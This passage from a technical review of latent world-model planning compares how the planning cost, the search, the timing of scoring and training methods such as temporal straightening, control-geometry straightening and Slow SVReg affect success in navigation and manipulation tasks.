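The second run changed only the scale of the actions the planner passed to the predictor, which removed two thirds of the difference. For the third run, Singh trained a new model after finding four steps in the original data processing that were not in any of the released configuration files.

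Singh concludes only that the third run rules out a 20-point advantage in that model, the size the study was designed to detect. It does not establish a reversal, because the model reached so few goals of either kind that a real difference could have gone undetected. The study also used only one trained copy of each model, and took all its goals from recordings in which the data-collecting program ran out of time before reaching its target. The three runs do show that a large, carefully controlled effect in one model need not be a property of the method.

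Direct measurements of the encoders also disagree. In an encoder trained before the corrections, positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in the latent space as positions in the same room at the same physical distance. That encoder reflected the wall, but the corrected model did not, since its squared latent distance was 4% smaller across the wall. Singh measured the 1.79 ratio in only one encoder and does not use it to explain the planner's behavior. The two measurements suggest that how a particular copy of LeWorldModel is trained can affect whether its latent distance reflects the wall.

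The choice of goal had a larger effect than any of this. Singh ran the weights released by Maes and colleagues on 50 recordings. The planner succeeded in 84% of cases when the goal was the dot's position 25 steps after the start, but in only 8% when the goal was the target that the recording program had been steering towards, even though it had three times as many actions. The 25-step goals were on average 46 units from the start, and the targets about 136. When the goal was the dot's position 100 steps after the start, the planner succeeded in 14% of cases.

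This explains how one method can have a published success rate of about 87% but score 1.7% in another study. It also caused confusion about the original result. The version of LeWorldModel's appendix that Singh used specified goals 100 steps ahead and a limit of 150 actions, while the current version specifies 25 steps and 50 actions.

### Accurate predictions and poor plans

If missing dynamics caused the failures, models that predict better should also plan better. Singh compared three models by their error in predicting the next embedding, on a scale where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. The last two columns come from the follow-up study, in which Singh changed only the planning cost:

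| Model | Prediction error | Latent distance, 25 steps | Latent distance, 100 steps | Decoded position, 100 steps | Time-gap network, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first model | 0.829 | 78% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 14% | 70% | 34% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 26% | 88% | 98% |

For goals 25 steps away, success rose with accuracy, but with 50 cases per model the differences could be due to chance. For goals 100 steps away, the least accurate model did best by far, while the other two often travelled too far. With a limit of 50 actions, the least accurate model finished 41 units from the goal on average. The other two finished 123 and 117 units away, farther than an agent taking random actions (111 units).

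The models also differed in other ways, so we can't draw a firm conclusion about accuracy. The first model's predictor received one frame at a time while the others received three, and the training data had been processed differently. Still, choosing a model by its prediction error would have been a poor choice for distant goals.

The follow-up gives good reasons to think that the planner's cost function caused the failures. When Singh had the corrected model predict 75 steps ahead along recorded trips, three times as far as the planner plans, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. However, the model's latent distance levels off and then falls slightly at long range, so a plan that moved the dot away from a distant goal could score better. In 26 of the 37 cases that the planner failed, the dot ended farther from the goal than it started.

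Replacing the planning cost with one based on decoded position raised success from 26% to 88%. Replacing it with a network trained on time gaps, much like TRM, raised success to 98%. With either cost, the most accurate model outperformed Singh's first model. Planning with the time-gap network also reached 98% of goals 25 steps away, so success no longer depended on the distance to the goal.

Singh attributes the last ten percentage points to the wall, because the time-gap network can give longer estimates across it and a cost based on decoded position cannot. That is plausible, but the difference is five goals out of 50 in a single model. The improvement from 26% to 88% is much better established, and it didn't require a cost that included information about the wall.

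The released weights gave the opposite order, 70% with decoded position and 34% with the time-gap network. One reason is that the time-gap network is trained on embeddings of real pictures but applied to predicted embeddings. This mismatch made little difference in the corrected model, but it raised the network's average error from 10.4 to 18.0 frames in the released model, whose predictions are less accurate. Singh reduced the error to 8.2 frames by adding predicted embeddings to the training pairs. The 34% comes from this improved version, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

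Another measurement fits the weighting account. A linear probe read position equally well from two of Singh's models that differed greatly in effective rank, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread across. The model with an effective rank of 18.6 reached 66% of goals 100 steps away, while the corrected model, with an effective rank of 67.8, reached 26%. Spreading the embeddings over more directions would tend to reduce position's share of the distance, though the two models also differed in how Singh prepared their training data.

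### The time at which a plan is scored

Another possible explanation is the planner's timing. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026), Vesessook and Yang studied planners that look $H$ steps ahead but carry out only the first $K$ before planning again. The usual planning objective depends on the predicted state after $H$ steps, which such a planner may never reach.

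Suppose the dot is ten steps from its goal and the planner looks 25 steps ahead but carries out only five before replanning. Any sequence that ends at the goal gets the best possible score, including one that spends its first five steps moving away. The planner may choose that sequence, carry out those five steps, and face the same choice when it replans. It could keep doing this even if its predictor and distance measure were perfect.

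Vesessook and Yang fixed planning in PushT and TwoRoom by scoring the predicted state after $K$ steps instead. Summing the scores over all predicted steps largely fixed planning in a wider set of standard tasks. A usable model can therefore have a poor success rate under the usual scoring.

These changes were not enough for "deceptive navigation". On TwoRoom's Far Door test, planning with the best of these cost functions reached 26.5% of goals, while a method that steered towards intermediate points reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Scoring an earlier state probably cannot help when the correct first steps increase the distance to the goal. It may even make the planner less likely to choose such detours, because their benefit comes after the scored state.

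The timing also cannot explain the failures reported by Li and colleagues and by Singh. In both studies the planner carries out all 25 steps before it replans, so it scores the same state it tries to reach.

### When the search misses a good plan

A planner can also fail with an adequate cost function if it never tries a good action sequence. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a failure of the cost function by using that function to score a sequence known to work. If this sequence has a lower cost than every sequence the planner tried, they call the failure a search failure. If the planner tried a sequence with an equal or lower cost, they call it a scoring failure.

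Jia and colleagues applied this to DINO-WM in Wall, a one-door arena similar to TwoRoom. The planner failed on 25 of 64 tasks, often because the agent stayed on the starting side. In 19 of the 25, a scripted route through the door had a lower cost than any sequence in the final round of the search. When they started the search from suitable pieces of recorded trips, the planner solved 59 tasks instead of 39, with the same cost function and about the same amount of computation.

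A search failure does not rule out a problem with the latent distance, however. If the predictor is accurate and the known sequence ends at the goal, almost any distance measure will place its predicted end state close to the goal, so the latent distance can pass this test and still be misleading everywhere else. It also guides every round of the search, and Li and colleagues' experiments show how much this can matter. They used the simulator to pick the truly best sequence from each final round. Even with this perfect selection, planning reached only 20.7% of goals when latent distance had guided the search, compared with 99.3% when TRM had guided it.

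In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the problem was the predictor rather than the latent distance used as the planning cost. Jia and colleagues measured how well this distance separated successful from failed plans, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 when computed from the image the plan actually led to, but 0.54 when computed from the predicted embedding. The evidence from TwoRoom points the other way, so neither explanation holds for latent planning in general.

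Planning success can also be misleading. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* reports that planning solved 91% of PointMaze episodes, but the best-scoring action sequence at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one from the same search.

### Experiments that would decide

Each explanation predicts that a different repair should work. An experiment can therefore separate them by making one change at a time on the same trained models and the same goals:

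| Change | If success rises, a likely cause was |
|---|---|
| Run each candidate sequence in the simulator and encode the real outcome | Inaccurate predictions |
| Score by straight-line distance between decoded positions | Too little weight on position |
| Score by shortest route between decoded positions, where straight-line distance fails | A cost that takes no account of walls |
| Score the state that the planner will actually reach before replanning | The time of scoring |
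| Start the search from a sequence that is known to work | The search |
| Lengthen the predicted sequence until it can reach the goal | Plans that end too early |

For LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, the second change has worked in two independent studies. The last change matters on other tasks. Alrasheed and colleagues raised success on distant goals in robot-arm tasks from 30% to 47% by predicting as far as the goal, and to 76% by supplying nearby intermediate goals from an expert.

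A test for a visual shortcut should use goals that are close to the start in a straight line but far by the shortest route. On Li and colleagues' cases, straight-line position already reaches more than 90%, so a cost that reflects the wall has little room to do better. Far Door appears more suitable. Singh's pairs match on straight-line distance, so the trip across the wall is usually longer. A second set should match on route length, to check whether longer trips explain any difference.

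The predictor needs its own test at the wall. Low average error on recorded trips is weak evidence that it has learned how the wall affects the dot, because the recording program steered the dot to the door and would seldom have pushed it into the wall. A planner tries many action sequences that do push it into the wall. Researchers could place the dot beside the wall, give the predictor an action that pushes into it, and decode the predicted position. If the dot appears on the other side, the dynamics are missing. If it stops at the wall and the planner still fails, the predictor has the dynamics but the planner's cost function does not use them.

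In a related test, Maes and colleagues moved the dot to a random place partway through a video. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply, much more than when they changed the dot's colour. This shows that the model predicts continuous motion. But a predictor that always forecast a small movement would produce the same rise, even if it hadn't learned where the wall is. A more informative comparison would move the dot by one normal step, either through the wall or across open floor.

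## Which training methods make latent distance follow the dynamics?

Some training methods change the encoder's embeddings so that plain latent distance predicts travel time better. Others, such as the trajectory reachability model, train a separate function to estimate travel time and give that estimate to the planner.

### Planning with straightened paths

Temporal straightening, which penalises turns in the path of embeddings, changes the embeddings themselves. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. A small trainable network, the projector, reduced each image patch from 384 numbers to 8. In the tests below, the agent carried out a whole plan without taking a new picture, and every goal was reachable within 25 steps:

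| Task | Search method | Frozen DINOv2 | With projector | With projector and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (two rooms, one door) | Gradient descent | 53% | 80% | 91% |
| Wall | Cross-entropy method | 87% | 92% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze | Gradient descent | 35% | 44% | 94% |
| U-shaped maze | Cross-entropy method | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Medium maze | Gradient descent | 41% | 72% | 83% |
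| Medium maze | Cross-entropy method | 88% | 93% | 87% |
| PushT | Gradient descent | 56% | 70% | 77% |
| PushT | Cross-entropy method | 71% | 71% | 80% |

Straightening helped most in the U-shaped maze with gradient descent, where it raised the success rate from 35% with frozen features to 94%. With the cross-entropy method, the same two models scored 88% and 94%, a difference of three episodes in 50, and in the medium maze there was no difference. Frozen DINOv2 features contain nothing about the rules of a maze, yet the cross-entropy method's more thorough search reached most of these goals with them. Much of the benefit of straightening therefore seems to be that it makes gradient descent work.

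Straightening helped an image encoder trained from scratch even more, raising its success on Wall from 1% to 85% with gradient descent and to 90% with the cross-entropy method. Since neither search worked without straightening, the original model must have had a more basic fault, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its features had degraded. Straightening may have fixed a failed training run, so these results are weak evidence of how it affects distances in a model that trained properly.

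Wang and colleagues also tried two other losses that use time. A smoothness loss penalises large changes between successive embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{smooth} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert^2$$

If its weight is too high, different states end up with nearly the same embedding. A contrastive loss pulls together frames from a short time window and pushes apart other frames from the same recording. This can separate two states that are close in the maze if the agent wandered for a long time between them. Wang and colleagues found that neither loss improved planning, but they compared them only in PushT, with gradient descent, so the result doesn't show which loss gives the best distances in a maze.

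### Why gradient descent improves

Wang and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem about linear dynamics, in which each embedding follows from the last by

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the embedding changes without an action, and $B$ determines what the action adds. If $A$ is the identity matrix $I$, the embedding changes only when the agent acts. The number $\varepsilon = \lVert A - I \rVert$ measures how far the dynamics are from that case.

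Under this assumption, the planning cost is shaped like a bowl, which may be steep in some directions and shallow in others. The condition number $\kappa$ is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest one that isn't zero. When it is large, gradient descent is slow, because a step small enough for the steep direction makes hardly any progress in the shallow one. For a plan of $K$ predictions, the theorem gives

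$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2 \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

where $\kappa(B)$ is the ratio between the most and the least that $B$ stretches any action. Suppose $\kappa(B) = 1$. For the five predictions in these tests, the bound is 1.2 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 5.0 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For 25 predictions, it is 2.6 and about 15,000.

A low curvature loss implies a small $\varepsilon$ only in the directions that the recordings cover, and only if successive steps have similar lengths and the actions change gradually. The linear assumption also fits poorly in the cases that matter most here. In an embedding that records position, a push to the right has one effect on open floor, another at a wall and a third at a teleporter, and no single $A$ and $B$ can describe all three. The theorem explains why a search is fast, but it doesn't show that the distance being minimised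 follows travel time.

### Matching turns to actions

Straightening penalises every turn in a path, including the turns that an agent makes deliberately. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, propose a loss that allows those turns. Write $\Delta z_t$ for the change in the embedding at step $t$. For every pair of steps in a window of $N$ steps, control-geometry straightening (CGS) compares the angle between the two changes with the angle between the two actions:

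$$\mathcal{L}_{CGS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{t \ne s} \bigl[\cos(\Delta z_t, \Delta z_s) - \cos(a_t, a_s)\bigr]^2$$

The window is three steps long by default. The method needs only the pictures and actions that world models already use. If an agent moves right and then up, the loss is lowest when the embedding also turns by a right angle.

The two losses should have opposite effects at a wall. Suppose a route runs along one arm of a U-shaped maze, round the bend and back along the other arm. Straightening this route in the latent space lowers the curvature loss and moves the two arms apart, matching the long travel time between them. CGS favours keeping the bend, which leaves the arms close together. Fu and Ning prove that, with linear dynamics and sufficiently varied data, a matching loss closely related to CGS is zero exactly when $A = I$ and all actions of the same size move the embedding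 equally far. In TwoRoom, such an embedding would be a scaled copy of the floor plan, so latent distance would measure the straight line through the wall.

Both losses improved planning in TwoRoom about equally. With 128 candidate sequences per round of the cross-entropy method, LeWorldModel succeeded in 76.7% of cases without either loss, 97.3% with temporal straightening and 95.3% with CGS. This fits the earlier finding that a planner can do well in TwoRoom using only the straight-line distance between positions.

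CGS could follow the dynamics at a teleporter, though nobody has tested this in a trained model. In the lap of twenty steps through a teleporter, every action is the same push to the right, so the loss is lowest when all steps point the same way. Counting only neighbouring steps, the squared errors add up to 8 if the positions lie on a line and about 0.05 if they lie on a circle. CGS still favours a curve when jumps are rare. If the ball continues straight ahead 1,000 times for every jump, the squared error in CGS is 8 per jump for a line and about 1.2 for an arc that turns by 13.5 degrees at each position, whereas the ordinary curvature loss is lower for the line.

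CGS helped most in TwoRoom with gradient descent, where it raised success from 41.3% to 70.7%. With MPPI, a search method that averages all candidate sequences and gives more weight to those with lower costs, it raised success from 64.0% to 77.3% in PushT and from 59.3% to 79.3% in the cube task. On Reacher, CGS made little difference with MPPI and slightly lowered success with the cross-entropy method. Fu and Ning argue convincingly that this is because the same action moves Reacher's fingertip in different directions depending on the arm's current angles, so the angles between actions are a poor guide to the angles between movements. The action alone predicts nothing about the fingertip's next movement ($R^2$ = −0.006), but the action and the arm's angles together predict it well (0.983). In PushT, the action alone predicts the agent's next movement almost perfectly (0.999).

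### What a stop-gradient leaves in the embedding

Ren and colleagues trace poor latent distances to the way a model avoids collapse. A stop-gradient fixes the target during each update, while a regulariser lets the encoder change it. To compare the two, they assume a linear encoder and the best possible linear predictor, which gives

$$\text{without stop-gradient: } \mathcal{L} = \text{variance of } z_{t+1} - \text{explained variance}$$

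$$\text{with stop-gradient: } \mathcal{L} = \text{constant} - \text{explained variance}$$

The explained variance is the part of the next embedding that the current one predicts. Without a stop-gradient, the encoder can lower the loss by removing anything unpredictable, such as camera noise. A stop-gradient removes the penalty for encoding noise, so the noise stays in the embedding. A short recording makes this worse because random noise appears partly predictable by chance.

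A simple test used a point moving around a circle, which the model observed through 32 noisy readings. When trained on 250 frames with a stop-gradient, the encoder produced scattered points with no visible circle. Without the stop-gradient, it recovered the circle with the points in the right order. The stop-gradient did worst when the point moved fast, which the theory doesn't explain.

The regulariser in the successful model was sliced variance regularisation (SVReg):

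$$R = \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\max(0,\; 1 - \text{std}(z \cdot u))^2\bigr]$$

The regulariser picks a random direction $u$ and penalises the embeddings only if their standard deviation along $u$ is below 1. If it checked each coordinate separately, two identical coordinates could both pass. LeWorldModel's Gaussian regulariser is stricter, but Ren and colleagues argue that states along a recorded trip need not follow a Gaussian distribution.

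### How a resting object disappears

Removing whatever is hard to predict can also remove things the planner needs. A block on a table stays still until the agent touches it, so its rare movements are hard to predict from the agent's actions. The agent's own arm moves constantly, but the actions explain nearly all of that movement.

Suppose an embedding has room for one factor and already holds the arm. Let $\varphi$ be the fraction of a factor's value that carries over to the next step, and let $\delta$ be the share of its variance that the current state and action can't predict. Ren and colleagues show that a new factor $j$ starts to displace the existing factor $i$ if

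$$\text{without stop-gradient: } \delta_i - \delta_j - (\varphi_i - \varphi_j)^2 > 0$$

$$\text{with stop-gradient: } \varphi_i(\varphi_j - \varphi_i) > 0$$

In an invented example, the arm has $\varphi = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.02$, and the block has $\varphi = 0.97$ and $\delta = 0.06$. Without a stop-gradient, the result is about −0.045, so the learned representation excludes the block. With a stop-gradient, the result is 0.063, and the representation includes it.

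The trained models fitted this account. In PushT, a probe for the resting block scored −0.27 with SVReg, worse than always guessing the average, and 0.72 when SVReg was combined with a stop-gradient. These embeddings had 128 numbers, so lack of room is not an obvious explanation for the low score. In the cube task, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. SVReg failed to learn the cube's height in exactly the runs whose untrained encoder revealed least about it. When Ren and colleagues trained with a stop-gradient for 20,000 steps and then switched to SVReg, every run kept the height, so the problem was learning the object in the first place.

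Their remedy, Slow SVReg, makes slowly changing things easier to keep. It reserves an eighth of the embedding for slow channels $b$ and adds the loss

$$R_{slow} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_{t+1} - b_t \rVert^2}{2\,\text{Var}(b)}$$

Dividing by the total variance stops the model from lowering this loss by shrinking the channels. The predictor also starts from a copy of the current embedding and learns only the change, which is zero for an object at rest. In PushT, the probe for the resting block scored 0.12 with slow channels alone, 0.59 with the new predictor alone and 0.79 with both.

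These are the success rates, averaged over six trained copies, with distant goals in the mazes:

| Training method | U-maze, from above | U-maze, first person | Medium maze, first person | Cube | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 65.0% | 42.0% | 21.2% | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| Stop-gradient with straightening | 88.0% | 37.7% | 24.9% | 85.4% | 62.1% |
| Gaussian regulariser | 82.2% | 71.0% | 42.8% | 87.4% | 60.4% |
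| SVReg | 96.4% | 90.4% | 75.3% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| Slow SVReg | 98.7% | 95.6% | 92.9% | 89.1% | 87.3% |

Straightening helped in the U-shaped maze when it was seen from above, but not from a first-person view. SVReg did well where only the agent moves, and Slow SVReg did best in every column.

Slow channels could encourage the shortcut that made earlier JEPAs ignore a moving dot, because a background that is fixed within each recording has a slowness loss of zero. Ren and colleagues trained each simulated maze model, and the Reacher models, on a single recording, where this shortcut isn't available. They didn't test varied backgrounds in the object tasks either. Slow SVReg may therefore be more vulnerable to this shortcut than its results suggest.

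### Smooth paths or correct distances?

Ren and colleagues concluded that planning depends more on smooth paths than on the overall ranking of distances. They based this on a measure called jaggedness. To compute it, they encoded a smooth route and divided the length of its latent path by the path's length after averaging over nine steps. A smooth latent path scores about 1, and a zigzag scores higher.

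Their published averages support the conclusion only in part. Across the eight training methods they compared, these are the rank correlations with success on each task:

| Task | Smoothness of paths | Agreement of latent and true distance |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Medium maze | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Smoothness was a good guide in all three tasks. Agreement with true distance was useless in the U-shaped maze but a better guide than smoothness in the medium maze, where routes are longer and more varied. These figures are all imprecise because they are based on only eight methods.

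A jagged path makes planning harder because a correct step can briefly increase the distance to the goal, but a smooth path doesn't guarantee good planning. The straightened model had the smoothest paths in the U-shaped maze, with a jaggedness of 1.02, but ranked fifth of eight in planning. A likely reason is that its distances between nearby positions were the least accurate.

### Learning a distance from steps

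Even a well-organised embedding has a symmetric distance. Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns a distance $d$ that can differ by direction. Apart from some technical details, it solves

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[d(s,g)] \quad \text{while keeping } d(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every recorded step } s \to s'$$

The method pushes states apart in latent space while keeping the two states in each recorded step at most 1 apart. The distance between any two states can then grow only to the number of steps in the shortest recorded chain between them, which is the travel time. It needs only recorded steps, which can come from wandering agents. The method is weaker when the outcome of a step depends on chance, as in the teleport mazes.

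Contrastive successor features, which Myers, Zheng and colleagues turned into a distance in 2024, handle chance better. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an agent starting in $x$ is in $y$ at a random later time, where each further step into the future is less likely by a factor $\gamma$. The distance is

$$d(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)} = -\log \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $y$. Contrastive learning can estimate this ratio directly. The distance obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random, because going from $x$ to $z$ by way of $y$ can't be quicker than the first arrival at $z$.

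In the earlier choice between a 20-step walk and a risky teleporter, quasimetric learning wrongly favoured the teleporter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the successor distance for the teleporter route is equivalent to about 72 steps, so the 20-step walk is correctly shorter. But this result depends on the recorded agent's behaviour, which determines $p$.

### Adding travel time to a JEPA

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, add a directed distance to LeWorldModel. They originally called the method *Temporal-Distance JEPA*. Two small networks turn each embedding into a symmetric part $f$ and a directed part $h$, and the distance is

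$$d(x,y) = \lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert + \max_k \max\bigl(0,\; h_k(x) - h_k(y)\bigr)$$

For two frames $i < j$ from the same recording, training pushes $d(z_i, z_j)$ towards the logged gap $j - i$. For frames from different recordings, it penalizes distances below a set margin. The penalty is a rule of thumb, since two recordings can pass through the same place. A further loss compares five-step predictions with what happened. The method needs no rewards or true positions, but a logged gap equals the shortest travel time only if the recorded agent took a shortest route.

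On the same 50 test cases per task, with ten planning seeds and one trained copy of each model, the success rates were:

| Model | TwoRoom | Reacher | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 97.4% | 96.0% | 83.6% | 68.0% |
| RC-aux | 98.6% | 96.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Temporal-Distance JEPA | 100.0% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 82.2% |

The planner used the learned distance in TwoRoom and Reacher and ordinary latent distance in PushT and the cube task. Scores in TwoRoom could hardly improve, and the new model reached 99.0% there even with ordinary latent distance. The small gain in Reacher depends on scoring the whole predicted path. When the planner scored only the final state, the new model reached 74%, below LeWorldModel's 86%.

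The most surprising result was on PushT, where the learned distance had a higher rank correlation with logged time than latent distance did (0.91 against 0.79), but planning with it succeeded much less often (69% against 86%). Nearly all the failures with the learned distance came after the agent had touched the block. Bai and Xiong suggest that latent distance preserves fine differences in position that matter near contact. A distance that estimates elapsed time well can apparently still miss the small corrections needed to finish a task.

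They also report that a symmetric version of the learned distance did far worse in PushT, even when the planner used latent distance. That comparison used only one trained copy of each version, and copies trained the same way can differ greatly. Three copies trained with the five-step prediction loss but no time loss averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 43.5 points, while three trained with both losses averaged 79.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

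### Reachable within a budget

RC-aux, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, learns the answer to a yes-or-no question: can the agent get from $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps? For two frames that are $\Delta$ steps apart in one recording, the correct label is

$$y = 1 \text{ if } h \ge \Delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The network outputs a probability $R(z, z', h)$, and training uses the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Frames from other recordings always count as unreachable. The method also replaces LeWorldModel's one-step prediction loss with a loss over several steps.

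The same pair gets different labels for different budgets, so the network can't succeed just by recognising that two frames come from the same recording. Without those extra negative labels, it could classify every pair using a fixed background, as happened in Sokoban. If the network is perfect, summing $1 - R$ over the budgets $h = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ gives exactly $\Delta$, so RC-aux learns a directed time estimate in another form. The network can still use appearance to guess $\Delta$.

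The planner can ignore $R$ and rely on the reshaped embeddings, or it can lower the cost of plans that pass through a state from which the goal seems reachable in time:

$$C_{RC} = C \cdot \max(m,\; 1 - \lambda R)$$

Here $C$ is the usual latent cost, $\lambda$ sets the influence of $R$, and $m$ is a small minimum. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $R = 0.9$, the cost falls by 45%.

RC-aux improved success in four of five tasks. The largest gain was on Wall, where success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. In TwoRoom, success reached 98.0%. The gain on Wall is consistent with a latent distance that accounts for the wall, but better predictions over many steps could also produce it.

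TEMPO uses a simpler, symmetric estimate. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a small network $F$ that maps each embedding to a new space in which distance measures time. The planner minimises a blend of this distance and ordinary latent distance. The original method keeps updating $F$ while the agent acts, but *Contingency Planning* trains it only on existing recordings and uses it to test whether a symmetric distance is enough when some actions can't be undone. In principle it isn't, because it gives the same value for going from one state to another and for going back.

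In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu (2026) trains a small network on sets of three embeddings from recorded trajectories to learn which states are closer in time to the goal. Replacing the planning cost with this network's output, while keeping LeWorldModel frozen, raised average success across four navigation and manipulation tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. Like the trajectory reachability model, this method improves planning without changing the embeddings.

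### Which methods faced a conflict between looks and time?

Most of these methods learn from the order of frames in recordings, and CGS also uses the actions as a reference. They differ more in how closely their tests separate appearance from travel time:

| Method | Closest test of looks against time |
|---|---|
| Temporal straightening | Heatmaps and one pair of runs in Teleported-PointMaze |
| Control-geometry straightening | Success rates in TwoRoom |
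| SVReg and Slow SVReg | First-person mazes, and city walks seen from opposite directions |
| Quasimetric reinforcement learning | Teleport mazes with coordinates as input, so appearance played no part |
| Contrastive successor features | Mainly mazes with coordinates as input |
| Temporal-Distance JEPA | Agreement with shortest routes in TwoRoom |
| RC-aux | Success rates on Wall and TwoRoom |
| TEMPO | A version of TwoRoom with a locked door |

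Bai and Xiong's test in TwoRoom is more direct than a success rate. They calculated the smallest number of actions needed for each of 2,048 state-goal pairs and compared it with the learned distance and the latent distance from the same trained model. The average rank correlation per goal was 0.708 for the learned distance and 0.282 for the latent distance. The learned distance is clearly the better guide, but this doesn't establish that it reflects the wall, because the straight-line distance between two dots also agrees well with route length in TwoRoom, especially within a room. Comparing matched pairs within a room and across the wall would settle the question.

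The city walks offer the best evidence from realistic pictures. Ren and colleagues trained encoders using only first-person images and actions from simulated walks through scans of real streets and buildings. Turning round changes the view completely without changing the walker's position. For each test image, they found the nearest embedding among training images facing more than 90 degrees away, and checked whether that match came from within five metres of the test image's position. In one scene, it did for 75% to 89% of test images with Slow SVReg, SVReg and the Gaussian regulariser. The rate was about 10% for the stop-gradient models, whether or not they used straightening, compared with 5% for an untrained encoder and 4% by chance.

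An encoder that only grouped similar views should fail this test, so the three methods that passed had learned to connect different views of a place. That ability must have come from training, because the untrained encoder did no better than chance. The test measures closeness in metres, not in steps. The two usually agree on an open street, but two sides of a wall can be close in metres and many steps apart, so that case would need a separate test.
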